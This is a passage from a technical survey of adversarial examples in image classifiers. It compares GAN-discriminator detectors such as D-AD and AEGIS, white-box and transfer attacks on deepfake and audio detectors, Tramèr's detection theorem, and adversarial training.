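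Smutny's single-digit discriminators are closer to the defence examined here, but they were reliable only against large perturbations. Much smaller perturbations can still do harm, as in Smutny's appendix, where perturbed images in the training data could make a classifier easier to attack even at ε = 0.01.

### Cowboy: an unmodified discriminator

In 2018, Santhanam and Grnarova argued with *cowboy* that an unmodified discriminator can detect attacked images, and they believed they were the first to use one this way. A properly trained discriminator should give high scores wherever real data lie, because low scores there would increase its loss. They reasoned that attacked images should then get low scores, but accepted that this does not follow automatically. In a small example with two clusters of points, their discriminator also gave high scores in empty regions far from any data. Whether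 attacked images fall into such regions therefore has to be tested by experiment.

They trained standard GANs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then attacked a simple classifier for each dataset with FGSM, BIM, PGD, a version of BIM with momentum, and the virtual adversary method, which searches for the direction in which the classifier's output is most sensitive.

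The results are violin plots, which show the distribution of scores for each group of images. Attacked images tended to score lower than real ones for every attack and dataset. The real CIFAR-10 images with low scores tended to contain patches and unnatural-looking artefacts, which suggests that the score responds to some aspect of image quality.

However, Santhanam and Grnarova do not report a detection rate, a false positive rate or an AUROC, and a detector can still perform poorly when scores differ consistently between clean and attacked images. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width and attacked images score half a standard deviation lower on average, the AUROC is 0.64. At a false positive rate of 5%, such a detector catches 13% of attacks. The main text also omits the perturbation budgets, so it is hard to know whether the perturbations were as small as 8/255.

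On SVHN with FGSM, Santhanam and Grnarova found that the average scores of real and attacked images already differed early in GAN training, and that further training affected detection less than it affected the cleaning step described below. This seems to conflict with the large swings between checkpoints that Kong and Ramanan found. The early difference may arise because early generators produce noisy images and the discriminator learns to give noise low scores, but Santhanam and Grnarova did not test this. The two results may also be compatible, because the averages can stay apart while the overlap between the two groups' scores changes a good deal.

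### Cowboy's cleaning step

After flagging an image, *cowboy* tries to recover the correct label. It looks for a generated image that resembles the input and that the discriminator considers real, and gives that image to the classifier. Starting from random numbers $z$, it uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\|x - G(z)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log D(G(z)).$$

The first term is the squared difference between the generated image and the input $x$. The second penalises generated images with low scores, and σ sets the balance between the two. Defense-GAN uses only the first term. The main experiments run 5,000 steps for each image.

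The table shows the classifier's accuracy on attacked images before and after cleaning. On unattacked images, accuracy was 0.97 for MNIST and 0.78 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, cleaned | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| BIM | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
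| Virtual adversary | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The best-known result is for PGD on MNIST, where cleaning raised the classifier's accuracy from 2% to 81% (0.02 to 0.81 as fractions). The paper's introduction misprints these figures as 0.02% and 0.81%.

The BIM result makes the PGD result harder to interpret. BIM and PGD are nearly the same procedure, and both cut MNIST accuracy to 0.02, yet cleaning recovered 81% of labels after one and 15% after the other. The two attacks probably had different settings. On Fashion-MNIST, cleaning inputs perturbed by the virtual adversary attack lowered accuracy further, from 0.50 to 0.34.

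Compared with Defense-GAN, the discriminator term improved accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points, and by about 5 on average across the 20 combinations of attack and dataset. So the discriminator has learned something useful about which generated images look right. The comparison doesn't test detection, because in this step the discriminator scores the generator's candidates, not the attacked photograph. The results also leave out real images that the detector flags by mistake. Cleaning replaces those with generated approximations too, and some that were classified correctly before would presumably be misclassified afterward.

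### D-AD: scoring the image and the label together

Wang and colleagues write that the perturbations in an attack image are "often not detectable by the Discriminator", and that this is why GAN-based detectors have done poorly on adversarial examples. Their method, D-AD (discriminator-based anomaly detection), also checks whether the image fits the label that the classifier gave it.

The GAN is an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN. Its generator receives a class label along with the random numbers and is trained to produce an image of that class. Its discriminator outputs the usual probability $D(x)$ that the image is real and a probability $p_D(c \mid x)$ for each class $c$. In training, the discriminator learns to tell real images from fakes and to classify both. All the real images are clean, so it never trains on adversarially perturbed images.

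If $\hat{c}$ is the classifier's label for an image $x$, the detector calculates

$$S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat{c} \mid x)$$

and flags the image if $S_d$ is below the threshold. Adding the logarithms treats the two outputs as independent probabilities.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the discriminator gives an ordinary cat photograph a realness score of $D(x) = 0.9$ and a 95% probability of being a cat. If the classifier labels it "cat", $S_d$ is about −0.16. An attacker then alters the photograph so that the classifier labels it "dog". The realness score falls only slightly, to 0.85, but the discriminator gives "dog" a probability of just 2%, so $S_d$ falls to about −4.1. Nearly 99% of the drop comes from the label term.

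Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 image classifier with targeted versions of FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. In the high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks, the classifier had to give the attacker's chosen label a probability above 90%. The table gives the pAUC-0.2 for these attacks and the average detection rate over false positive rates up to 20%.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Average detection rate | Tiny-ImageNet | Average detection rate |
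|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-AD | 0.1881 | 94% | 0.1532 | 77% |
| ADA | 0.1593 | 80% | 0.1312 | 66% |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.0576 | 29% | 0.0571 | 29% |
| Generator only | 0.0181 | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| Guessing | 0.0200 | 10% | 0.0200 | 10% |

ADA is an earlier detector that models the classifier's internal features separately for each class. f-AnoGAN is a GAN-based anomaly detector that does not use class labels. Detectors like it score an image by how badly the generator reproduces it, often combined with the discriminator's output. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) gives the simplest such score, a weighted average of $-\log D(x)$ and the reconstruction error.

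The generator-only version uses only the reconstruction error for the class the classifier predicted. It did slightly worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 because the generator couldn't accurately reproduce even clean photographs. On MNIST, where reconstruction is easier, it reached 0.1525. It was also slow, taking 12.9 seconds per image compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator.

Wang and colleagues also measured the system defeat rate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 14%. In the grey-box setting, the defeat rate stayed close to zero at every perturbation size they tried. Among GAN discriminators that have never trained on attacks, this is the best result against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

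The results look somewhat better than an operator should expect, partly because the clean test images include only those that the classifier labelled correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the classifier's accuracy was 61%, so the test left out 39% of clean images. The discriminator is most likely to disagree with the classifier on these images, and it would probably flag many of them. Those flags might be welcome, since the classifier mislabelled the images, but they would still be alarms without an attack.

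The size of the FGSM attack is also uncertain. The paper's May 2021 version gives ε = 0.3, while a later version gives 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for MNIST. The D-AD results for FGSM are the same in both versions to four decimal places, so at least one description of the attack is probably wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 perturbation was limited to either about 13/255 or about 77/255, and the larger one would be easy to see.

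D-AD's advantage over ADA depends on how carefully the researchers set ADA up. In the May 2021 version, ADA scored only 0.0298 on the high-confidence CIFAR-10 attacks. Its score rose to 0.1593 after they compressed the features before modelling them. D-AD still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin.

### Which term does the work?

The label term is in effect a second classifier. It is low whenever the discriminator's class output differs from the classifier's label, whether or not the picture looks real. If D-AD detects perturbed inputs mainly through this term, its success is little evidence for *cowboy*'s claim that the real-or-fake score is enough.

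Running the detector with $\log D(x)$ alone and with $\log p_D(\hat{c} \mid x)$ alone would show how much each term contributes, but Wang and colleagues don't report this ablation. They compare the full discriminator score with the generator's reconstruction error and with a combination of all three measures. The poor result of f-AnoGAN, which lacks class information, suggests that the class term matters, but f-AnoGAN differs from D-AD in too many other ways to confirm this.

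Some of their other results support the reading that the discriminator acts as a second classifier. Among the CIFAR-10 attacks that D-AD detected, the class that the discriminator ranked as most likely was correct for 83% of high-confidence attacks and 82% of low-confidence ones. The share over all attacks may be lower, because D-AD is more likely to detect an attack when the discriminator disagrees with the classifier.

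The paper's plots of the discriminator's internal features support the same conclusion. When attacks made the classifier label cats as dogs, the attacked cats were well separated from clean dogs. In the version of the detector that uses features from the classifier's first layer, the attacked cats followed the same distribution as clean cats, yet that version still had a pAUC-0.2 of 0.1805. It apparently detected these attacks because they looked like normal cats with the wrong label, not because they looked unreal.

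The real-or-fake term may contribute more on MNIST's handwritten digits. In a similar plot for MNIST images, attacked 0s were separate from both clean 0s and clean 1s, and Wang and colleagues note that successful attacks need larger perturbations on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

This also suggests how *cowboy*'s results and Wang and colleagues' remark could both be right. Attacked images can score lower on average, as Santhanam and Grnarova found, even if most of them can't be detected individually at an acceptable false positive rate. The two papers also used different attacks, and Carlini–Wagner usually needs smaller changes than FGSM. The detection rate of an unmodified discriminator on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would settle the question, but neither paper reports it.

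*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) draws the same distinction for models that estimate densities directly. A detector can reject an image $x$ because $p(x)$ is low, so the image is unlike any real image, or because $p(x, \hat{c})$ is low, so it is unlike real images with the label $\hat{c}$. In a two-dimensional example, both rules rejected points far from all the data, but only the second rejected points on the manifold of the wrong class. D-AD resembles the second rule because $\log p(x) + \log p(\hat{c} \mid x)$ equals $\log p(x, \hat{c})$, but only loosely, since $D(x)$ is not a density.

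A detector that uses the label can still miss adversarial inputs. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* constructs an almost optimal model of two classes that has undetectable adversarial examples. The model is perfect for one class and replaces the other with a uniform distribution over the whole space. A small perturbation can then turn a correctly classified input into an undetected error about half the time.

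If D-AD's detection does depend mostly on the label term, a GAN may not be necessary. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues based the discriminator on ResNet-18, the same design as the classifier it protects. A natural baseline would be an ordinary second ResNet-18, trained without a generator, that flags an image when it gives the first network's label a low probability. They did not include this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of D-AD's performance comes from the GAN. The plain version might do worse, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same data, and GAN training may make the discriminator's mistakes less similar to the classifier's.

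### AEGIS: a discriminator trained on attacks

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, July 2026) uses a discriminator called SemantiGAN to sort images into six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional and geometric. Patch attacks change a small region heavily, functional attacks alter properties such as texture, and geometric attacks rotate, shift or warp the image. SemantiGAN learned these categories from 100,000 clean and 100,000 attacked Tiny-ImageNet images. It is therefore a supervised attack classifier that uses a GAN in training, not a retained discriminator in the sense used here.

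A further stage makes ten randomly altered copies of the image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and checks how stable the classifier's labels are. The "flip score" is the fraction of copies that get a different label from the original, so it is 0.4 if four of the ten do. Four other measures cover disagreement among the copies, the similarity of their early and middle features, and uncertainty about the class. A small network turns the five measures into an amount of evidence for each class. If the total evidence is $E$, the uncertainty is $6/(6+E)$, so it is 1 with no evidence and 0.1 when $E$ is 54. The operator can send highly uncertain images to a person.

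The test set had 10,000 clean images and 10,000 for each type of attack.

| Attack | AUROC of the full system |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.961 |
| PGD | 0.942 |
| Patch | 0.910 |
| Functional | 0.894 |
| Geometric | 0.883 |
| PGD combined with geometric changes, not used in training | 0.865 |

The last row tests the discriminator on unfamiliar attacks, though the test is fairly easy because the discriminator had trained on both components separately. *AEGIS* also reports AUROCs of around 0.84 to 0.86 for other unseen attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. These results can't be compared directly with D-AD's on the same dataset because the measures differ, D-AD did not train on any attacks, and *AEGIS* gives no perturbation budget for FGSM or PGD.

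On its own, the discriminator detected 89.6% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of clean images, with a precision of 93.4%. These figures are consistent only if about 37.5% of the test images were attacked. Boughdiri and colleagues describe a test set in which 83% were attacked, which would give a precision above 99%. They may have tested the discriminator on a different mix of clean and attacked images.

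Unlike the D-AD paper, *AEGIS* includes an ablation. Removing the discriminator lowered the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.875 and accuracy from 90.7% to 86.2%. This suggests that the discriminator is an important part of the system, but the published algorithm runs it first and never uses the result. The final decision depends only on the five stability measures. The text is also inconsistent about whether the discriminator rejects images early or passes every image on to the later stages.

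It is also unclear how the final network can recognise five kinds of attack when the researchers trained it only on clean images. The implementation may well differ from the description, but as written, the ablation is weak evidence that the discriminator helps. The advantage over other detectors is also small. *AEGIS* reports an AUROC half a percentage point above the best competitor's 0.916 and gives no margin of error for the difference.

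Boughdiri and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, with complete access to the classifier's architecture, weights and gradients. But none of their attacks uses the discriminator's gradients or tries to keep the stability measures normal, so the tests are grey-box by the definitions used here. In some tests the attacker knew even less, because the attacks were generated on two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The AUROC in those tests was between 0.882 and 0.912. The June 2026 preprint of *AEGIS* lists adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

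## Detecting perturbed inputs when the attacker knows the detector

D-AD, the detector that checks both how real an image looks and how well it fits the classifier's label, stopped almost every attack when the attacker didn't know about it, but none when the attacker knew it fully and could change the image without limit. Recent detectors of generated images have failed white-box tests with much smaller perturbations. Real attackers may know less than these tests assume, but they can sometimes succeed anyway.

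### Why a discriminator can be attacked

In GAN training, the generator improves by following the discriminator's gradients towards higher scores. An attacker who has the discriminator's weights can follow the same gradients, starting from a photograph instead of random numbers.

With an ordinary retained discriminator, the attacker needs an image within the budget that the classifier gets wrong and that scores at least τ. D-AD sets a harder condition. For a target label $t$, such as "dog", the attacker needs

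$$f(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad \log D(x') + \log p_D(t \mid x') \ge \tau,$$

so both networks have to take the cat for a dog.

The weighted-sum example from the first section gives an idea of how much harder it is to fool the discriminator as well. In that example, a perturbation of 8/255 raised the classifier's sum by 0.96. Suppose the attacker also has to raise a second sum, in the discriminator, whose weights are the same size but have unrelated signs. About half of the pixel values can be changed to raise both sums, but changing any of the others raises one sum and lowers the other by the same amount. An attacker who wants to raise both equally can therefore raise each by about 0.48, which is half the original effect but still more than 20 times the effect of random noise. Doubling the perturbation to 16/255 brings both back to 0.96.

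If the detector uses only a real-or-fake score, the attacker may need almost no extra effort to evade it. In this example, the ordinary attack on the classifier barely changes that score, so the attacker only has to keep the score from falling.

### D-AD's white-box test

Wang and colleagues also ran their system defeat test against a white-box attacker, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a false positive rate of 14%. They used PGD to keep each perturbation within a fixed size.

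The grey-box attacker almost always failed, but the white-box attacker, who could make perturbations of any size, defeated the system on every image. The lack of a size limit makes this result less informative, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a genuine photograph of a dog, which both networks should accept.

The results at limited perturbation sizes are more informative about the defence. Defeating both networks took larger perturbations than defeating the classifier alone, and more optimisation steps at the same size. D-AD therefore makes the attack harder, even for someone who knows everything about it. Wang and colleagues add that an attack takes hundreds of steps, while detection takes a single pass through the discriminator. This is not very reassuring, because a pass takes 0.002 seconds on their hardware, so hundreds of steps would probably take a few seconds.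 The attacker may also need only one image to succeed.

Another problem is that the attack objective, as printed, would make the images easier to detect. D-AD flags images with low discriminator scores, so the attacker should be trying to raise those scores. But the attacker minimises the printed objective, which includes the discriminator's two outputs with a plus sign, and this would push the scores down.

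The printed formula is probably a misprint. Wang and colleagues tried several weights for the discriminator term and chose 5 because it defeated both networks most often. If the term had worked against the attacker, a weight near zero should have done best, and the attack's success on every image would be hard to explain. But if the experiment used the printed formula, the test was weak and D-AD is easier to defeat than the results suggest. Anyone relying on the exact curves should check the journal version, published in January 2023, or their released code.

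Even with the sign corrected, the attack adds two probabilities where the detector adds their logarithms, so it doesn't optimise exactly the score the detector uses. A better attack might succeed with smaller perturbations.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten earlier detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker ignored the detector. Attacks tailored to each detector broke all ten. On simple datasets, these attacks needed slightly larger changes, but on more complex ones the attacked images still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties other researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. This weakens the case for basing white-box detection on the off-manifold hypothesis, because ordinary attacks may produce off-manifold images only because nothing in their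 objective keeps the images on the manifold.

### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt strong detection claims. Its theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it labels the clean photograph correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of it. Rejecting the clean photograph counts as a failure, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

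Suppose that the system has an error rate of at most β by this definition. Tramèr proves that anyone who has it can build a classifier that never rejects anything and has an error rate of at most β against attacks of size ε/2. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the original system's. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
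2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust on a cat photograph at 8/255, or eight steps per pixel value. An attacker changes the photograph by up to four steps, and the system rejects the result. The new classifier then searches up to four steps around the attacked image. Every image in that range is within eight steps of the original photograph, so the system either labels it "cat" or rejects it. The search must find at least one accepted image, because the original photograph is in range, and the classifier therefore answers "cat".

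Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If someone sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. It also rejects some clean images, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Together, these results mean a reject option can at most double the perturbation budget a system withstands at a given error rate, unless a slow classifier can be more robust than a fast one. Doubling the budget would still be useful, but the results reported for most published detectors seem to imply a much larger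 gain.

### Checking detection claims

The theorem turns a surprising claim about detection into a claim about classification, where researchers have a better idea of what is possible. Most papers don't report the error rate that the theorem uses, so Tramèr estimates it from the figures they do report:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error rate}).$$

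The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector accepts. The estimate is conservative because an image that fails in two ways counts twice.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results. ADA is the detector that D-AD narrowly beat. Roth and colleagues' detector adds noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's outputs change.

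| Detector | Attack size (ε) | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 2.9 (straight-line distance) | at least 75% | 30% |
| *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* | 2.7 (straight-line distance) | at least 43% | 36% |
| *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* | 26/255 per pixel value | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 per pixel value | at least 66% | 79% |

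The last detector passes, but this means only that its claim is not surprising. It could still fail against a better attack.

The check is easy to apply to a retained discriminator. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255. A detector tested at 8/255 would imply a more robust classifier than that if its false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors added up to less than 21%. At D-AD's threshold, false positives alone account for 14 percentage points, leaving 7 for missed attacks and classification errors. If more robust classifiers were developed, stronger detection results would become plausible.

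In one of the 14 papers, even a test against an attacker who knew the detector gave a misleading result. The detector appeared to resist attacks that changed MNIST digits by up to 8.9 in straight-line distance. That is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often have submitted a real image of another digit. The published attack must have been too weak to find this solution.

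Some detector designers could object that they never claimed robustness to every attack. Many tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance. The theorem doesn't contradict the narrower claim that a detector catches PGD images made without knowledge of it. D-AD's near-zero grey-box defeat rate is a claim of this kind, and the white-box test shows why it shouldn't be read as a broader one. The theorem also doesn't cover patch attacks, because the usual measure of patch size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

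### What the slow classifier leaves open

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. The new classifier has to search a region with thousands of dimensions for an accepted image, and no practical method is guaranteed to find one when the detector is a neural network. A robust detector could therefore exist without leading to a usable robust classifier. The 12 surprising claims could also be true if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones.

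Tramèr doubts this, because the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data, not computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending this to new images. Earlier researchers also proved that, for one artificial classification task, robustness requires more data however much computation is available. Tramèr's construction uses the original detector without further training, so it needs no extra data. If the detection claims were true, extra computation at test time would overcome the apparent shortage.

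The evidence is inconclusive. Researchers have constructed other artificial tasks where a classifier can be robust only if it is slow. Tramèr replies that human vision is presumably both fast and robust on ordinary photographs, so we may learn little about real images from these tasks.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, provide some support for Tramèr's view. The best certified classifier in the paper had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. A fast certified detector from another group reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. Weak attacks can't explain these results, and the reject option allowed twice the budget at almost the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

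### White-box attacks on detectors of generated data

Someone who wants to pass off a generated image as real only has to fool the detector. *Evading Deepfake Image Detectors With White and Black Box Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that lowered a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to below 0.1, which means the detector usually ranked fakes as more real than real photographs.

Newer detectors have done no better. In *RAID*, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven purpose-built detectors of generated images, four of which they had retrained on suitable fakes. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. At 8/255, it was at most 0.03 for all seven. One detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on unaltered images and 0.00 at both budgets.

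These figures somewhat overstate the danger from a forger, because the attack also perturbed the real photographs to make them look fake. A forger would normally alter only the fakes. The AUROC would still fall if the altered fakes scored as more real than untouched photographs, but perhaps not to zero. Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe the perturbations as imperceptible. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the images in the released dataset averaged 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255.

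Several of the seven detectors are convolutional networks trained, like a discriminator, to separate real images from fakes, though none is a discriminator kept from GAN training. Their training task was easier than a discriminator's, with fixed generators and many examples. There is little reason to expect a discriminator to be more robust than they are.

In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran white-box tests on TruMix, their detector for recordings that combine speech and background sound. TruMix, which is also not a GAN discriminator, labels the speech and the background each as real or synthetic. The attacker tries to make it label a partly or wholly synthetic recording as entirely real. PGD succeeded on 75% of recordings at the smallest budget and 97% at the largest. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, succeeded on 99%.

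However, only 22% to 27% of the attacks counted as valid evasions, which also had to preserve most of the words and the speaker's voice, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 decibels. This requirement is sensible, since a garbled recording wouldn't deceive anyone, but the test probably makes the attacks look less effective than they were, because it checks the words by running a speech recogniser on the attacked recording. At the smallest budget, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 45 decibels, well above the 30 that Zheng and colleagues associate with minor distortion, yet the word-preservation score averaged only 61%. In a related test, synthetic speech over a synthetic background scored 0% at 35 decibels. The recogniser probably couldn't transcribe many of these recordings before the attack either.

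The comparison between TruMix and Nes2Net-X, another recent detector, shows that accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to robustness. On unattacked recordings with background sound, TruMix had an AUROC of 0.956 and Nes2Net-X had 0.781. But at one budget, PGD fooled TruMix 95% of the time and Nes2Net-X 62% of the time. AutoAttack fooled Nes2Net-X 87% of the time at the same budget, so a researcher who had tried only PGD would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

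### How much access attackers need

Few attackers have a detector's weights because most deployed detectors are proprietary, as Eddoubi and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that an insider might have full knowledge. An attacker without the weights can still compute a perturbation on other detectors and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the one in use.

Eddoubi and colleagues measured this in several ways. The table gives the AUROC at 16/255.

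| What the attacker used | Detectors tested | AUROC on unaltered images | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested detector itself | The seven in the main group | 0.73–0.99 | 0.00–0.05 |
| The other six in the group | The seven in the main group | 0.73–0.99 | 0.02–0.36 |
| All seven | Four simple classifiers built on existing image networks | 0.82–0.89 | 0.65–0.75 |
| All seven | Five recent detectors from other researchers | 0.70–0.93 | 0.15–0.67 |

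Secrecy protected some of these detectors much better than others. The results in the second row are alarming, but the attacker there had a group of detectors that usually included one much like the target. Attacks computed on a single detector transferred well mainly to others with a similar design. For example, perturbations made for CLIP-based detectors fooled other CLIP-based detectors but hardly affected two convolutional ones. An attacker who used the whole group did not need to know the target's design.

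The last two rows are closer to what an outsider would face. The four simple classifiers lost 13% to 28% of their AUROC, so they still had some ability to detect fakes. Three of the five recent detectors lost 20% to 25%, but the other two fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. An operator who kept a detector secret would not know in advance which outcome to expect. A detector that fails on *RAID*'s images is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

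In a very small test of 50 generated images, the attack also reduced the accuracy of commercial detectors. Sightengine's fell from 66% to 0% and HIVE's from 60% to 44%.

Image processing can remove some of the attack's effect. When Eddoubi and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the loss of AUROC in the main group fell from 55–98% to 3–61%. This could help a retained discriminator that accepts only small images, like the one in *CIPHER*, although shrinking also removes evidence that the image is fake. The attacks in *RAID* were not designed to survive resizing, and an attacker who expected resizing could design attacks that do.

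The results for audio are more favourable to the defender. Zheng and colleagues trained a substitute detector on the same data as TruMix and computed attacks on the substitute. TruMix gave the target label to only 12.6% of these attacks, and 1.1% were valid evasions. They call this test grey-box, but it differs from the grey-box attacks defined here because the attacker was trying to fool a detector. The substitute had a much simpler design and mainly used evidence from speech, which may explain why so few attacks transferred. A single substitute is also a weaker test than the groups of detectors in *RAID*.

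An attacker who can submit recordings and see the verdicts doesn't need a substitute detector. With 100 queries per recording, almost every attack got the target label, but nearly all the recordings were badly distorted and only 0.13% were valid evasions. After 5,000 queries, 9.75% were valid. For real speech over a synthetic background, the rate was 23.5%, close to the overall rate with full access to the weights. An operator can make such attacks harder by limiting queries, but not once the attacker has a copy of the detector.

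An attacker's natural substitute for a retained discriminator is one from another GAN trained on similar data. Perturbations might transfer poorly between the two, since Pathak and Dufour found that separately trained copies of the same GAN can leave different flaws for a detector to learn. D-AD's label term may be easier to imitate, because any classifier trained on the same classes learns a similar task. Attacks on the protected classifier alone rarely got past D-AD, but the *RAID* results suggest that attacks on several classifiers at once might transfer better.

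## Adversarial training of the classifier and of the discriminator

Adversarial training works fairly well for classifiers. Recent adversarially trained classifiers still correctly label about 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs under strong attack at 8/255, while an ordinary classifier gets 0%. There is less evidence on discriminators, and designers disagree about what a discriminator should do with a perturbed photograph.

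### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y).$$

The maximum is over perturbed versions $x'$ of each photograph $x$, and the minimum is over the network's weights θ. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. One training step then works like this:

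1. Take a batch of labelled photographs, for example 128 of them.
2. Run PGD against the network's current weights, often for about ten steps, to find a version of each photograph with a high loss.
3. Calculate the loss on these perturbed versions, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, and discard the perturbed versions.

Suppose the classifier gives a clean photograph of a cat a 95% probability of being a cat. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 0.05, so ordinary training would hardly change the weights. PGD finds a perturbed version with a probability of only 10% and a loss of 2.3. Adversarial training changes the weights to raise that probability. The old perturbation may no longer be the worst one for the new weights, so PGD searches for a new one the next time training uses this photograph.

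The third step treats the perturbed image as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. Roughly, if the attack has found the true maximum, lowering the loss at that image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not guarantee this if the attack does not reach the maximum, so the quality of the training attack matters a great deal.

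Adversarial training takes more computation with each PGD step, because every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Training with ten attack steps therefore takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

The GAN objective also combines a minimum with a maximum, which helps explain why people call both processes adversarial training. But a generator improves over thousands of updates, whereas PGD has no weights and carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Adversarial training of a classifier also doesn't lead to a point where the network can only guess, as GAN training ideally does for the discriminator, because a small perturbation budget normally prevents the attacker from turning a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog.

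### Why one-step training can fail

Replacing PGD with FGSM, which needs only one attack step, could avoid most of the extra computation. But that step goes straight to the edge of the perturbation budget, so it finds a high loss only if the loss keeps rising along the way.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that changing each pixel of a photograph by $t$ levels in the FGSM direction gives a loss of $0.1 + 0.1\,t(8-t)$, with a budget of eight levels. At $t = 0$ the loss is 0.1, so the correct label has a probability of 90%. The loss is rising there, so FGSM jumps to $t = 8$, where the loss is 0.1 again, and training on that image changes almost nothing. But at $t = 4$ the loss is 1.7 and the correct label has a probability of only 18%. PGD with a step size of two levels reaches that point in two steps.

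Training can itself create this shape. It can lower the one-step loss either by making the network robust to every perturbation within the budget or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM lands at a point where the loss is low. Training that uses only FGSM does not favor the first outcome over the second. When the second happens suddenly, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD collapses.

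One-step training can work. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, a small network from a 2020 paper on fast adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for the larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. The fast method takes its single step from a random point within the budget, which helps, but an engineer still has to check the result with a multi-step attack.

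More generally, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a network won't resist strong attacks if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples. Even PGD can be too weak with the wrong settings. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, an early version of *GAT*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) found that detectors trained with the step size Mądry and colleagues had used for their CIFAR-10 classifier were not robust.

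### How robust classifiers are now

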